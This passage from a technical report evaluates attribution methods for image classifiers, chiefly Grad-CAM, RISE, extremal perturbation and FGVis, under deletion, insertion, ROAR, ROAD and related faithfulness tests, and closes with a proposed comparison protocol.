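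Extremal perturbation beats Grad-CAM on insertion on all five networks but loses to it on deletion on four, as one would expect from a method that searches for a region worth keeping. The insertion results contradict those on VGG19bn, where extremal perturbation trailed Grad-CAM on both tests. Nourelahi and colleagues tuned the mask areas for each network, which may have helped extremal perturbation.

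Grad-CAM and RISE rank just ahead of extremal perturbation on average for the correctly classified photographs. On the random photographs, extremal perturbation comes first with an average rank of 2.0, ahead of RISE at 2.25 and Grad-CAM at 2.5. Half of each average comes from localisation tests. On deletion alone, Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP did better than all three methods.

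#### The same architecture with different training

Training alone can turn the insertion ranking almost upside down. These are the scores for two versions of ResNet-50:

| Method | Insertion, ordinary | Insertion, adversarial | Deletion, ordinary | Deletion, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.819 | 0.469 | 0.108 | 0.050 |
| Extremal perturbation | 0.809 | 0.481 | 0.122 | 0.057 |
| LIME | 0.803 | 0.471 | 0.108 | 0.042 |
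| Grad-CAM | 0.800 | 0.466 | 0.115 | 0.056 |
| Meaningful perturbation | 0.738 | 0.517 | 0.125 | 0.087 |
| SHAP | 0.631 | 0.536 | 0.077 | 0.039 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.630 | 0.530 | 0.086 | 0.045 |
| Gradient | 0.585 | 0.500 | 0.125 | 0.078 |

On ResNet-50, the four methods that ranked highest on insertion with ordinary training ranked lowest with adversarial training. The rank correlation between the two training conditions is −0.67 for insertion and 0.95 for deletion. Insertion rankings also changed on the other architectures. On all five, Integrated Gradients scored below Grad-CAM, RISE and extremal perturbation with ordinary training and above all three with adversarial training.

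The ranking probably changes because adversarial training makes a network's gradients smoother. Gradient maps of the ordinary ResNet-50 hit the object in 64.5 per cent of cases, and those of the adversarially trained one in 86.2 per cent. If the adversarially trained network's maps scatter their top-ranked pixels less, they avoid most of the disadvantage that scattered maps have on insertion. Grid size cannot explain the change, since both networks end in the same 7 by 7 grid.

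Adversarial training also changes which settings work best for a method. RISE worked best with its default 7 by 7 mask grid on the ordinary ResNet-50, but with a 4 by 4 grid on the adversarially trained one. A comparison using default settings would have put RISE at a disadvantage on the adversarially trained network.

#### How much of it is confidence?

Averaged over the methods, every adversarially trained network has better deletion scores and worse insertion scores than its ordinary counterpart. Nourelahi and colleagues attribute this to the networks' confidence. The average probability of the correct class was 0.89 for the ordinary ResNet-50 and 0.56 for the adversarially trained one. Across their networks, average confidence and average deletion score had a rank correlation of 0.88. They also show a photograph of a pay phone for which GoogLeNet and its adversarially trained version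 have similar-looking maps, but one map scores better on deletion and the other on insertion.

Dividing each score by the network's confidence gives a rough estimate of how much of the gap confidence explains. For Grad-CAM on ResNet-50, the insertion scores become 0.800/0.89 = 0.90 and 0.466/0.56 = 0.83. The gap shrinks from 0.334 to about 0.07, so confidence accounts for most of it. The deletion scores become 0.129 and 0.100, which removes only about half of the gap. Adversarially trained networks may lose confidence sooner when pixels are removed.

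Either way, they are right that deletion and insertion should not decide which of two networks has the better explanations if the networks differ in confidence. The reversal on ResNet-50 is a separate matter because all the methods on a network share one confidence level, which by itself can reorder them only through the averaging over photographs described above.

A few entries in these tables may be unreliable. Grad-CAM and CAM should produce the same map in a ResNet, but on one of the ResNet-50s trained on mixed images, Grad-CAM scored 58.8 per cent in the pointing game and CAM scored 91.1 per cent. A gap that large must come from an error or an unreported difference in the implementation.

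### ResNet34

Grad-CAM does have published deletion and insertion scores on ResNet34, contrary to the account above. Herdt and colleagues tested it along with DeepLift, Integrated Gradients and the plain gradient, but not RISE, extremal perturbation or FGVis. They used 500 ImageNet photographs, with grey as the replacement for deletion and blur for insertion.

| Method | Deletion, ResNet34 | Insertion, ResNet34 | Deletion, ResNet50 | Insertion, ResNet50 |
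|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLift | 0.045 | 0.679 | 0.044 | 0.706 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.052 | 0.663 | 0.052 | 0.683 |
| Gradient | 0.081 | 0.559 | 0.071 | 0.531 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.127 | 0.648 | 0.147 | 0.684 |

The methods rank in the same order on deletion for ResNet34 and ResNet50. On insertion, Grad-CAM ranks third on ResNet34 and second on ResNet50, where it leads Integrated Gradients by only 0.001. Grad-CAM's scores are lower on ResNet34 in both tests. This would be expected if the smaller network is less confident, but Herdt and colleagues don't report its confidence.

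The table's comparison is biased towards the other three methods because it shows the best result for each from many layers and several ways of smoothing the gradient, whereas Grad-CAM used one fixed layer. Some of the best insertion scores also come from a modified copy of the network, with smoother downsampling and nearly the same accuracy (73.12 per cent against 73.29 on ResNet34).

ResNet34 and ResNet50 react differently to changes in their strided layers. When Herdt and colleagues replaced the output of each strided layer after the first with an average over four small shifts of its input, ResNet50's accuracy fell from 76.15 to 73.00 per cent, while ResNet34's fell from 73.29 to 53.25 per cent. ResNet34 seems to depend much more on exactly which cells its filters land on. A pixel-level method such as FGVis might therefore gain more from the grid pattern on ResNet34 than on ResNet50,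 while Grad-CAM would not. Running the same FGVis program on both networks would test this.

### Transformers and other newer designs

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* compares 11 methods on ResNet-50 and two vision transformers, ViT-Base and CLIP. ViT-Base was trained on labelled photographs, and CLIP to match pictures with captions. The table gives Grad-CAM's scores on ImageNet and its rank among the 11 methods.

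| Model | Grid | Insertion | Place | Deletion | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7 by 7 | 0.630 | 1st | 0.165 | 11th |
| ViT-Base | 14 by 14 | 0.525 | 1st | 0.138 | 4th |
| CLIP | 7 by 7 | 0.384 | 2nd | 0.248 | 11th |

Kowsar and colleagues attribute the differences between the two transformers to training because, they say, both divide the image into 32-pixel patches. The benchmark's supplement, however, lists ViT-Base weights with 16-pixel patches. If the supplement is correct, Grad-CAM had a grid of 196 cells on ViT-Base but 49 on the other two models, and it came last on deletion only on those two. Grid size is at least as good an explanation as training, but three models are too few to decide between them.

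Across all 11 methods, the insertion rankings on ResNet-50 and ViT-Base were fairly similar, with a rank correlation of 0.86. For deletion, the correlation was only 0.41. In the adversarial-training comparison, however, deletion was the stable test, so neither test reliably gives the same ranking on a new classifier. These correlations use the raw scores. The benchmark's average ranks are less dependable, because the main paper lists Grad-CAM's average rank on ResNet-50 as 2.67 and the supplement lists it as 4.50.

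Some methods work differently on a transformer. Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that blocks negative gradients at every ReLU. ViT-Base has no ReLUs, and guided backpropagation scores exactly the same as the plain gradient on it, 0.257 on insertion and 0.163 on deletion. On ResNet-50, guided backpropagation scored 0.368 on insertion and 0.056 on deletion, much better than the plain gradient on both tests.

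FGVis could run into a similar problem, since its gradient filter also works at the network's nonlinear layers. The filter isn't limited to ReLUs, because its general form also limits negative activations. Wagner and colleagues used FGVis on a retina classifier with leaky ReLUs, which let small negative values through. But a transformer also moves information between patches through attention, which takes weighted averages of values across the image. Limiting activations elsewhere would not directly stop a mask from changing those weights.

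The same question applies to newer convolutional networks. *HyenaPixel* (Spravil, Houben and Behnke, 2024) replaces attention with very large filters and reaches 84.9 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. The network multiplies feature maps together element by element. A mask could increase these products without pushing any activation at a nonlinear layer past its limit, at least until the next such layer.

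The large filters also affect Grad-CAM. At 224 pixels, the last grid is 7 by 7 and the filters on it are 13 by 13, so every cell can draw on the entire photograph. Grad-CAM lays this grid over the image, so it relies more heavily on the assumption that each cell mainly describes the block beneath it. Grad-CAM has a high insertion score on ViT-Base, where attention also connects all the patches, which suggests that the assumption can still hold reasonably well.

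FGVis appears to have no published deletion or insertion scores on any of these newer designs. Before running those tests, it would make sense to repeat the absent-class experiment on them, in which FGVis optimizes an image of a lizard toward the class "limousine". If its filter against adversarial evidence failed there, a low deletion score on a transformer could come from such evidence.

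## Does a good score show that a map is faithful?

A low deletion score shows that the classifier's confidence fell quickly as the test replaced pixels, starting with those the map ranked highest. Concluding that the map is faithful requires further assumptions. Confidence must have fallen because the test removed evidence, not because the altered photograph looked unlike anything in the training data. The classifier must also have relied on that evidence in the intact photograph. Finally, a ranking made without the classifier must score clearly worse, since otherwise the score could reflect the photographs alone. Insertion requires the same assumptions, but about a rise in confidence.

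A map made without the classifier can score better than one made with it. On VGG19bn, a control map based only on edges and fine texture had a better deletion score than extremal perturbation.

### Lost evidence or a strange image

The main objection to both tests is distribution shift. A network trained on ordinary photographs can't be expected to respond sensibly to photographs full of grey holes, so its confidence may drop even if the holes miss everything it relied on. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90 per cent of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. An ordinary ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent, but new ResNet-50s trained on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53 per cent. The remaining pixels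 evidently held most of the information needed, but the ordinary network couldn't use it in that form.

Distribution shift can change the ranking of the methods because it lowers some curves more than others, depending on the pattern of the masked pixels. Scattered grey specks disturb far more of a network's first-layer windows than a solid square of equal area, so two maps can get different scores for reasons unrelated to the evidence they mark. The replacement images that Picard and colleagues compute for each network reduce the shift but don't remove it.

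### Retraining the network

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR ("remove and retrain"). It computes a map for every training and test photograph, replaces the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels with the mean colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the result. The lower the new network's accuracy, the better the map. Because the new network was trained on damaged photographs, the damage alone should no longer lower its accuracy.

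Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, all popular methods, did worse than removing pixels at random, and SmoothGrad was no improvement. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that averages squared gradients and one that takes the variance of the gradients, did far better than random. Hooker and colleagues did not test any of the four methods compared here.

One objection to ROAR is that it tests a retrained network, while the map describes the original. For the classifier that recognises cars by the road beneath them, a faithful map marks the road. ROAR removes the road, and the retrained network learns to use the bodywork instead. Accuracy hardly falls, so the faithful map gets a bad score.

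Hooker and colleagues concede that the networks differ, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't drop, other pixels may hold the same information, and accuracy should fall sharply once all of those are removed too.

The ROAR paper's own example, on artificial data, shows that retraining can hide which features the original model used. Each data point has 16 features, only four of which depend on the label, and a least-squares model is fitted to them. Without retraining, removing the other twelve features first made accuracy fall quickly, so the worst possible ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until the four informative features began to be removed. The paper counts this as a success for ROAR. But a shared disturbance affects all 16 features, and the original model gave weight to the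 twelve because they help cancel it. ROAR correctly showed that the label could be predicted without those twelve, which is a fact about the data, while the test without retraining came closer to showing what the model relied on.

A large drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a map is faithful either. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, ran ROAR on bird photographs with two rankings that ignore the network. The retrained network reached 71 per cent accuracy when half of the pixels were removed at random, but only 28 per cent when the same area was removed as a single random rectangle. Retraining compensates for scattered missing pixels better than for one large gap.

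ROAR therefore seems to favour compact maps, whereas ordinary deletion often favours scattered ones. The few ROAR results for the four methods fit this pattern. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) found Grad-CAM among the best methods on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel images, but did not repeat the test on ImageNet because ROAR needed too many training runs. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), also on CIFAR-10, Grad-CAM and extremal perturbation did slightly better than the paper's own method, and smoothing that method's maps closed the gap. FGVis appears to have no ROAR results, but its scattered pixels would probably lower its score.

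### Information in the shape of the holes

Retraining also lets the new network learn from the holes. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A reasonable map marks the object, ROAR replaces it with a constant colour, and the new network classifies the image by the position of the hole.

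They measured this leak by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks without any pixel values. With masks from one variant of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent on full images. The leak could help explain why gradient maps did worse than random removal in ROAR, since random holes contain no information about the class.

Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), fills holes so that they are hard to detect. It estimates each missing pixel from its eight neighbours:

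$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\left(x_{i,j\pm1} + x_{i\pm1,j}\right) + \tfrac{1}{12}\left(x_{i\pm1,j\pm1}\right)$$

where each bracket stands for the sum over four neighbours. If some neighbours are missing too, ROAD solves all the equations together. It then adds a little noise so that a network can't recognise the filled pixels by their smoothness.

Filling the holes this way made the results much more consistent. With a constant colour, the ranking from removing the most relevant pixels first had a rank correlation of about zero with the ranking from removing the least relevant first. With interpolation, the correlation was 0.61 with retraining and 0.58 without. Retraining made little difference to the rankings, as those with and without it had a correlation of 0.84 when the most relevant pixels went first and 0.94 when the least relevant did. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cuts computing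 time by about 99 per cent and avoids the objection that ROAR tests a different network.

Consistent results can still share a bias. Neighbouring pixels are highly correlated, so interpolation restores most of the information in an isolated pixel, but not an eye or a wheel inside a large removed region. ROAD should therefore also favour compact maps. Rong and colleagues tested only variants of Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation, so their results don't show how ROAD would rank the four methods.

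Song and colleagues checked for such a bias by blurring finished maps. A blur that uses only the map can't add information about the network, yet it improved the result in 76 of 81 comparisons with ROAR and 78 of 81 with ROAD. They correctly conclude that a better score alone doesn't show that a map is more informative. However, a blur can also make existing information easier to use, as it does when it suppresses noise in a photograph. Their random rectangles are stronger evidence of bias because they contained no information about the network that a blur could make easier to use.

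### Changes too small to see

A paper in the *International Journal of Computer Vision* avoids holes altogether. Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, shift every colour value by one step out of 255 in the direction that most harms the prediction:

$$x^* = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}\right), \qquad \epsilon = \frac{1}{255}$$

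Here $L$ is the network's loss, which rises as the probability of the correct class falls. The altered image looks the same to a person, and its distribution of colours hardly changes. The test starts from this image and restores the original pixel values in the order the map ranks them. With a good map, the probability recovers early, so a larger area under the curve is better.

A comparison of this test with deletion and insertion covered 15 combinations of network and data set. Besides 14 attribution methods, it included a random map, which should rank last, and an edge detector, which should rank second to last.

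| Test | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad | Edge map | Random map | Random map last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.310 | 0.295 | 0.332 | 0.302 | 2 of 15 |
| Insertion from black | 0.694 | 0.561 | 0.401 | 0.302 | 11 of 15 |
| Insertion from blur | 0.786 | 0.707 | 0.564 | 0.528 | 12 of 15 |
| Adversarial perturbation | 0.477 | 0.562 | 0.315 | 0.281 | 15 of 15 |

The random map's average deletion score is 0.008 better than Grad-CAM's. That gap is small compared with the variation between combinations, but deletion ranks the random map last in only two of 15 cases, so it is not a dependable test of faithfulness. Insertion from blur did much better on this check.

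The adversarial test is also biased. To a first approximation, restoring a colour value with gradient $g_i$ improves the loss by $\epsilon |g_i|$, so the best order is the order of gradient size. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient should therefore do well, and they took the top two places. Nieradzik and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the best map available, but their test mainly shows that it predicts the effect of tiny changes. A network could depend heavily on a wheel without being sensitive to invisible changes in the wheel's colour. The perturbation is also purely adversarial evidence, which extremal perturbation and FGVis are designed to exclude.

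SmoothGrad, which averages noisy gradients, scores very differently under these remedies. It did worse than random removal in ROAR but best in Nieradzik and colleagues' test. In ROAD, the version built on Integrated Gradients was among the best. Some of the disagreement may come from the different data sets and SmoothGrad variants, but each remedy also changes what the test measures.

### Low agreement between images and metrics

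A faithfulness metric can also be statistically unreliable. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) borrows its checks from psychological testing, where several raters score the same people. It treats each image as a rater of the attribution methods, so a reliable metric should rank the methods similarly on most images.

They measure this with Krippendorff's alpha:

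$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between images and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means that every image gives the same ranking, and 0 means that the rankings agree no better than chance. They also test whether the scores of different methods rise and fall together across images, and whether different metrics agree about the same maps.

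Tomsett and colleagues tested faithfulness metrics using a small network trained on CIFAR-10, four attribution methods and an edge detector. The metrics were the area over the perturbation curve, removing either the most or the least relevant pixels first, and a correlation measure that alters one pixel at a time. They found that the metrics could be unreliable across images, were sensitive to details such as the value used to replace pixels, and did not measure the same property.

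This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know whether one particular map is faithful, but it is less serious for averages. Suppose method X beats method Y on 60 per cent of a large set of images. Two randomly chosen images then give opposite rankings 48 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance, so alpha is only 0.04. But over 2,000 images, X's majority would be far too large to be due to chance. A published average can therefore rank two methods correctly and still be almost useless for choosing between two maps of one photograph.

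Low agreement between metrics is also harder to interpret than low agreement between images, because deletion and insertion measure different kinds of importance and some disagreement between them is legitimate. This disagreement becomes a problem when an author reports only one of the two scores and calls it "faithfulness".

### Good scores for maps that look meaningless

Chowdhury and colleagues tried to discredit the deletion and insertion metrics by constructing maps that score well but that people can't read. Their method, SHAPE, is a reversal of RISE that scores each pixel by the average drop in class probability when that pixel is hidden. Many of its maps are blotches spread over the whole photograph.

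| Network | SHAPE, deletion | SHAPE, insertion | RISE, deletion | RISE, insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.104 | 0.771 | 0.091 | 0.769 |
| ResNet101 | 0.088 | 0.844 | 0.150 | 0.788 |
| VGG16 | 0.101 | 0.731 | 0.099 | 0.755 |

SHAPE also beat Grad-CAM on both tests for all three networks. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that the metrics can give misleading scores and that people need to take part in the evaluation.

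The conclusion doesn't follow, because a map that looks meaningless may still be faithful if the classifier relies on things that people wouldn't notice. SHAPE computes its scores from the classifier's own responses, and Chowdhury and colleagues themselves describe it as faithful to the model. They object that its maps are hard to read and often mark areas away from the object, but the same objection would apply to a correct map of the road-dependent car classifier.

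SHAPE is also much closer to RISE than the pictures suggest. Let $p$ be the keep probability, $S(\lambda)$ the RISE score of pixel $\lambda$ and $\mathbb{E}[f]$ the average probability over all masks. If masking always lowers the class probability and both methods use the same masks, the SHAPE score is

$$N(\lambda) = f(I) - \frac{\mathbb{E}[f]}{1-p} + \frac{p}{1-p}\,S(\lambda)$$

Only the last term depends on the pixel, so with enough masks RISE and SHAPE rank the pixels identically. In the earlier four-patch example with all six pairs of patches, the RISE scores were 0.67, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. If the intact image has a probability of 0.9, the SHAPE scores are 0.73, 0.47, 0.37 and 0.37, in the same order.

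With a limited number of masks, SHAPE also inflates the importance of pixels that happened to be hidden more often. This may cause some of the blotches, especially since SHAPE's masks hide nine tenths of the image and leave only a weak signal. The study therefore shows that a map can score well despite being hard to read, but not that it can score well despite being unfaithful.

### Regions that cannot influence the output

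Proving for certain that a map is unfaithful requires pixels that the classifier could not have used. Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) construct such a case, called DiFull, in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*. They arrange four photographs in a 2 by 2 grid, pass each through the convolutional layers separately, and give each its own classification step. The class score for the top left photograph then can't depend on the other three, so any importance the map assigns to them is an error.

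When two photographs of the same class are placed in opposite corners and only one can affect the score, Grad-CAM wrongly highlights both. The gradients in the disconnected photograph are zero, but Grad-CAM applies a single weight per channel everywhere, including there. Layer-CAM, a variant that keeps a separate gradient for each cell, avoids the error.

This proves that Grad-CAM can mark irrelevant regions, but the result doesn't apply directly to an ordinary ResNet. A ResNet's classification step averages all cells equally, so both photographs would contribute to the score and highlighting both would be correct. The error depends on a classification step that treats positions differently, as VGG16's fully connected layers also do.

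RISE located the right photograph well in about half the cases and gave noisy maps in the rest. Rao and colleagues attribute this to masks that show relevant and irrelevant regions together. They used only 1,000 masks, and their measure, the share of positive importance inside the correct photograph, also seems to put RISE at a disadvantage, because RISE gives irrelevant regions the average probability over all masks rather than zero. If importance averages 0.5 in the correct quarter of the grid and 0.4 in the rest, only 29 per cent of the total falls in the correct quarter, even if every pixel there outranks every pixel elsewhere.

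Gradient methods pass DiFull almost perfectly because the gradients of disconnected pixels are zero by construction. A faithful map must pass, but passing is far from sufficient, and DiFull can't show whether a method properly ranks the pixels inside the correct photograph.

The experiment did not include extremal perturbation or FGVis. Extremal perturbation would probably have trouble when the mask area is large, since a mask that must keep 40 per cent of the grid has to include pixels from outside the correct quarter. FGVis's deletion game should leave the disconnected photographs intact, because its sparsity term penalises removing pixels and removing these would bring no benefit.

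### A case study with breast MRI

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (September 2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen examined how much the details of a test can change its conclusions. They trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and computed maps for 116 test scans. Of the four methods compared in this report, they included only Grad-CAM.

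They removed patches in four ways. Two replaced the patch with "black" or "white" values far outside the normal range of the scans, and a third used the lowest intensity in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, excluded the patch from the transformer's calculations, so it needed no replacement value. The table gives deletion scores for three methods and a random order. Gradient Attention Rollout traces attention through the layers and weights it by gradients.

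| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, no method clearly beats the random order, and HiResCAM scores slightly worse than random. The classifier's confidence seems to collapse whichever patches turn black. With attention masking, Grad-CAM beats the random order by 0.176. A researcher who tried only black patches might conclude that none of the maps was faithful.

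The ranking also depended on the test. Gradient Attention Rollout was best over the first 30 per cent of deletion, while Grad-CAM was best on insertion. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475. Much of its advantage over methods that ignore the class therefore came from targeting a specific class.

The study's claim that the rankings depend strongly on the protocol is somewhat too strong for the top two methods, which differ by at most 0.01 on deletion over the full curve, well within the reported intervals. The change in the gap between the maps and the random order is much better supported. The study covers one network with an accuracy of 57 per cent, and attention masking has no equivalent in ordinary VGG16 and ResNets.

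They recommend testing maps quantitatively before interpreting them clinically, treating plausibility to a clinician as a separate matter, and comparing class-specific methods separately from class-agnostic ones. They also recommend attention masking for transformers.

### A protocol for comparing the four methods

No single test escapes these problems, but a comparison of Grad-CAM, RISE, extremal perturbation and FGVis could rule out the most likely false explanations for a lead. For one network, it could run as follows:

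1. Use one downloaded set of weights, the same 2,000 validation photographs and the same target class for every method. RISE's deletion score on ResNet50 ranges from 0.091 to 0.28 between papers, so scores copied from elsewhere can't support a ranking. Choose any settings on separate photographs, as Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, do, so that no method benefits from tuning on the test set.

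2. Remove or restore 224 pixels per step until none are left, and break ties at random. Otherwise the step size could shift the scores, and an arbitrary rule could order the many tied pixels in Grad-CAM's maps.

3. Run both tests with grey, blur and ROAD's interpolation. FGVis searches with grey and extremal perturbation with blur, so a single replacement value would favour one of them. *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency mAP Comparison* found that even supposedly neutral replacement images affect both the maps and their scores.

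4. Score three control maps: random pixels, random squares and an edge map. The random controls show how far distribution shift alone moves the curves for scattered and for compact holes. The edge map shows how well a method could do without the classifier.

5. Score a slightly blurred copy of every map. If the blur changes the order of the methods, their smoothness explains at least part of the ranking.

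6. Score every map again at a matched resolution, by averaging it over the cells of the network's last grid and enlarging all the results in the same way. This prevents a fine map from winning deletion merely because it scatters its top-ranked pixels. The original maps still need scores of their own, since averaging also discards any real detail that FGVis has found.

7. Compare methods by their difference on each photograph, and report the average difference with a 95 per cent interval and the share of photographs each method wins. The interval guards against reading chance as a lead, and the share shows whether the average says much about individual maps.

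8. Run RISE with five random seeds, and do the same for FGVis, which starts from a slightly noisy mask. A lead smaller than the variation between seeds is not a lead.

9. Give RISE, extremal perturbation and FGVis the same number of passes through the network. Otherwise a method could win because it had more computing time, as RISE may have done against LIME in 2018.

Pairing two methods' scores by photograph can narrow the interval for their average difference considerably. Suppose each method's deletion scores have a standard deviation of 0.14 across photographs, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.8. With 2,000 photographs, the interval is about ±0.004 if the analysis pairs the scores, but ±0.009 if it treats them as independent samples. A lead of 0.006 would be detectable only in the paired analysis.

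A budget of 4,000 passes per map would suit the three methods that need the most compute. RISE could use 4,000 masks. Extremal perturbation could run 500 iterations for each of four areas, and FGVis could run 500 iterations for each of four values of $\lambda$, with each iteration counting as one forward and one backward pass. Grad-CAM needs far fewer passes and would serve as the low-compute reference. Extremal perturbation normally runs for more than 500 iterations, so a second run with its published settings would show whether the budget hurt its results.

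The comparison would take about 190 million passes per network, including the controls and the blurred and matched copies. Scoring the maps would account for more than half of these, so dropping one replacement value would save more passes than dropping extremal perturbation.
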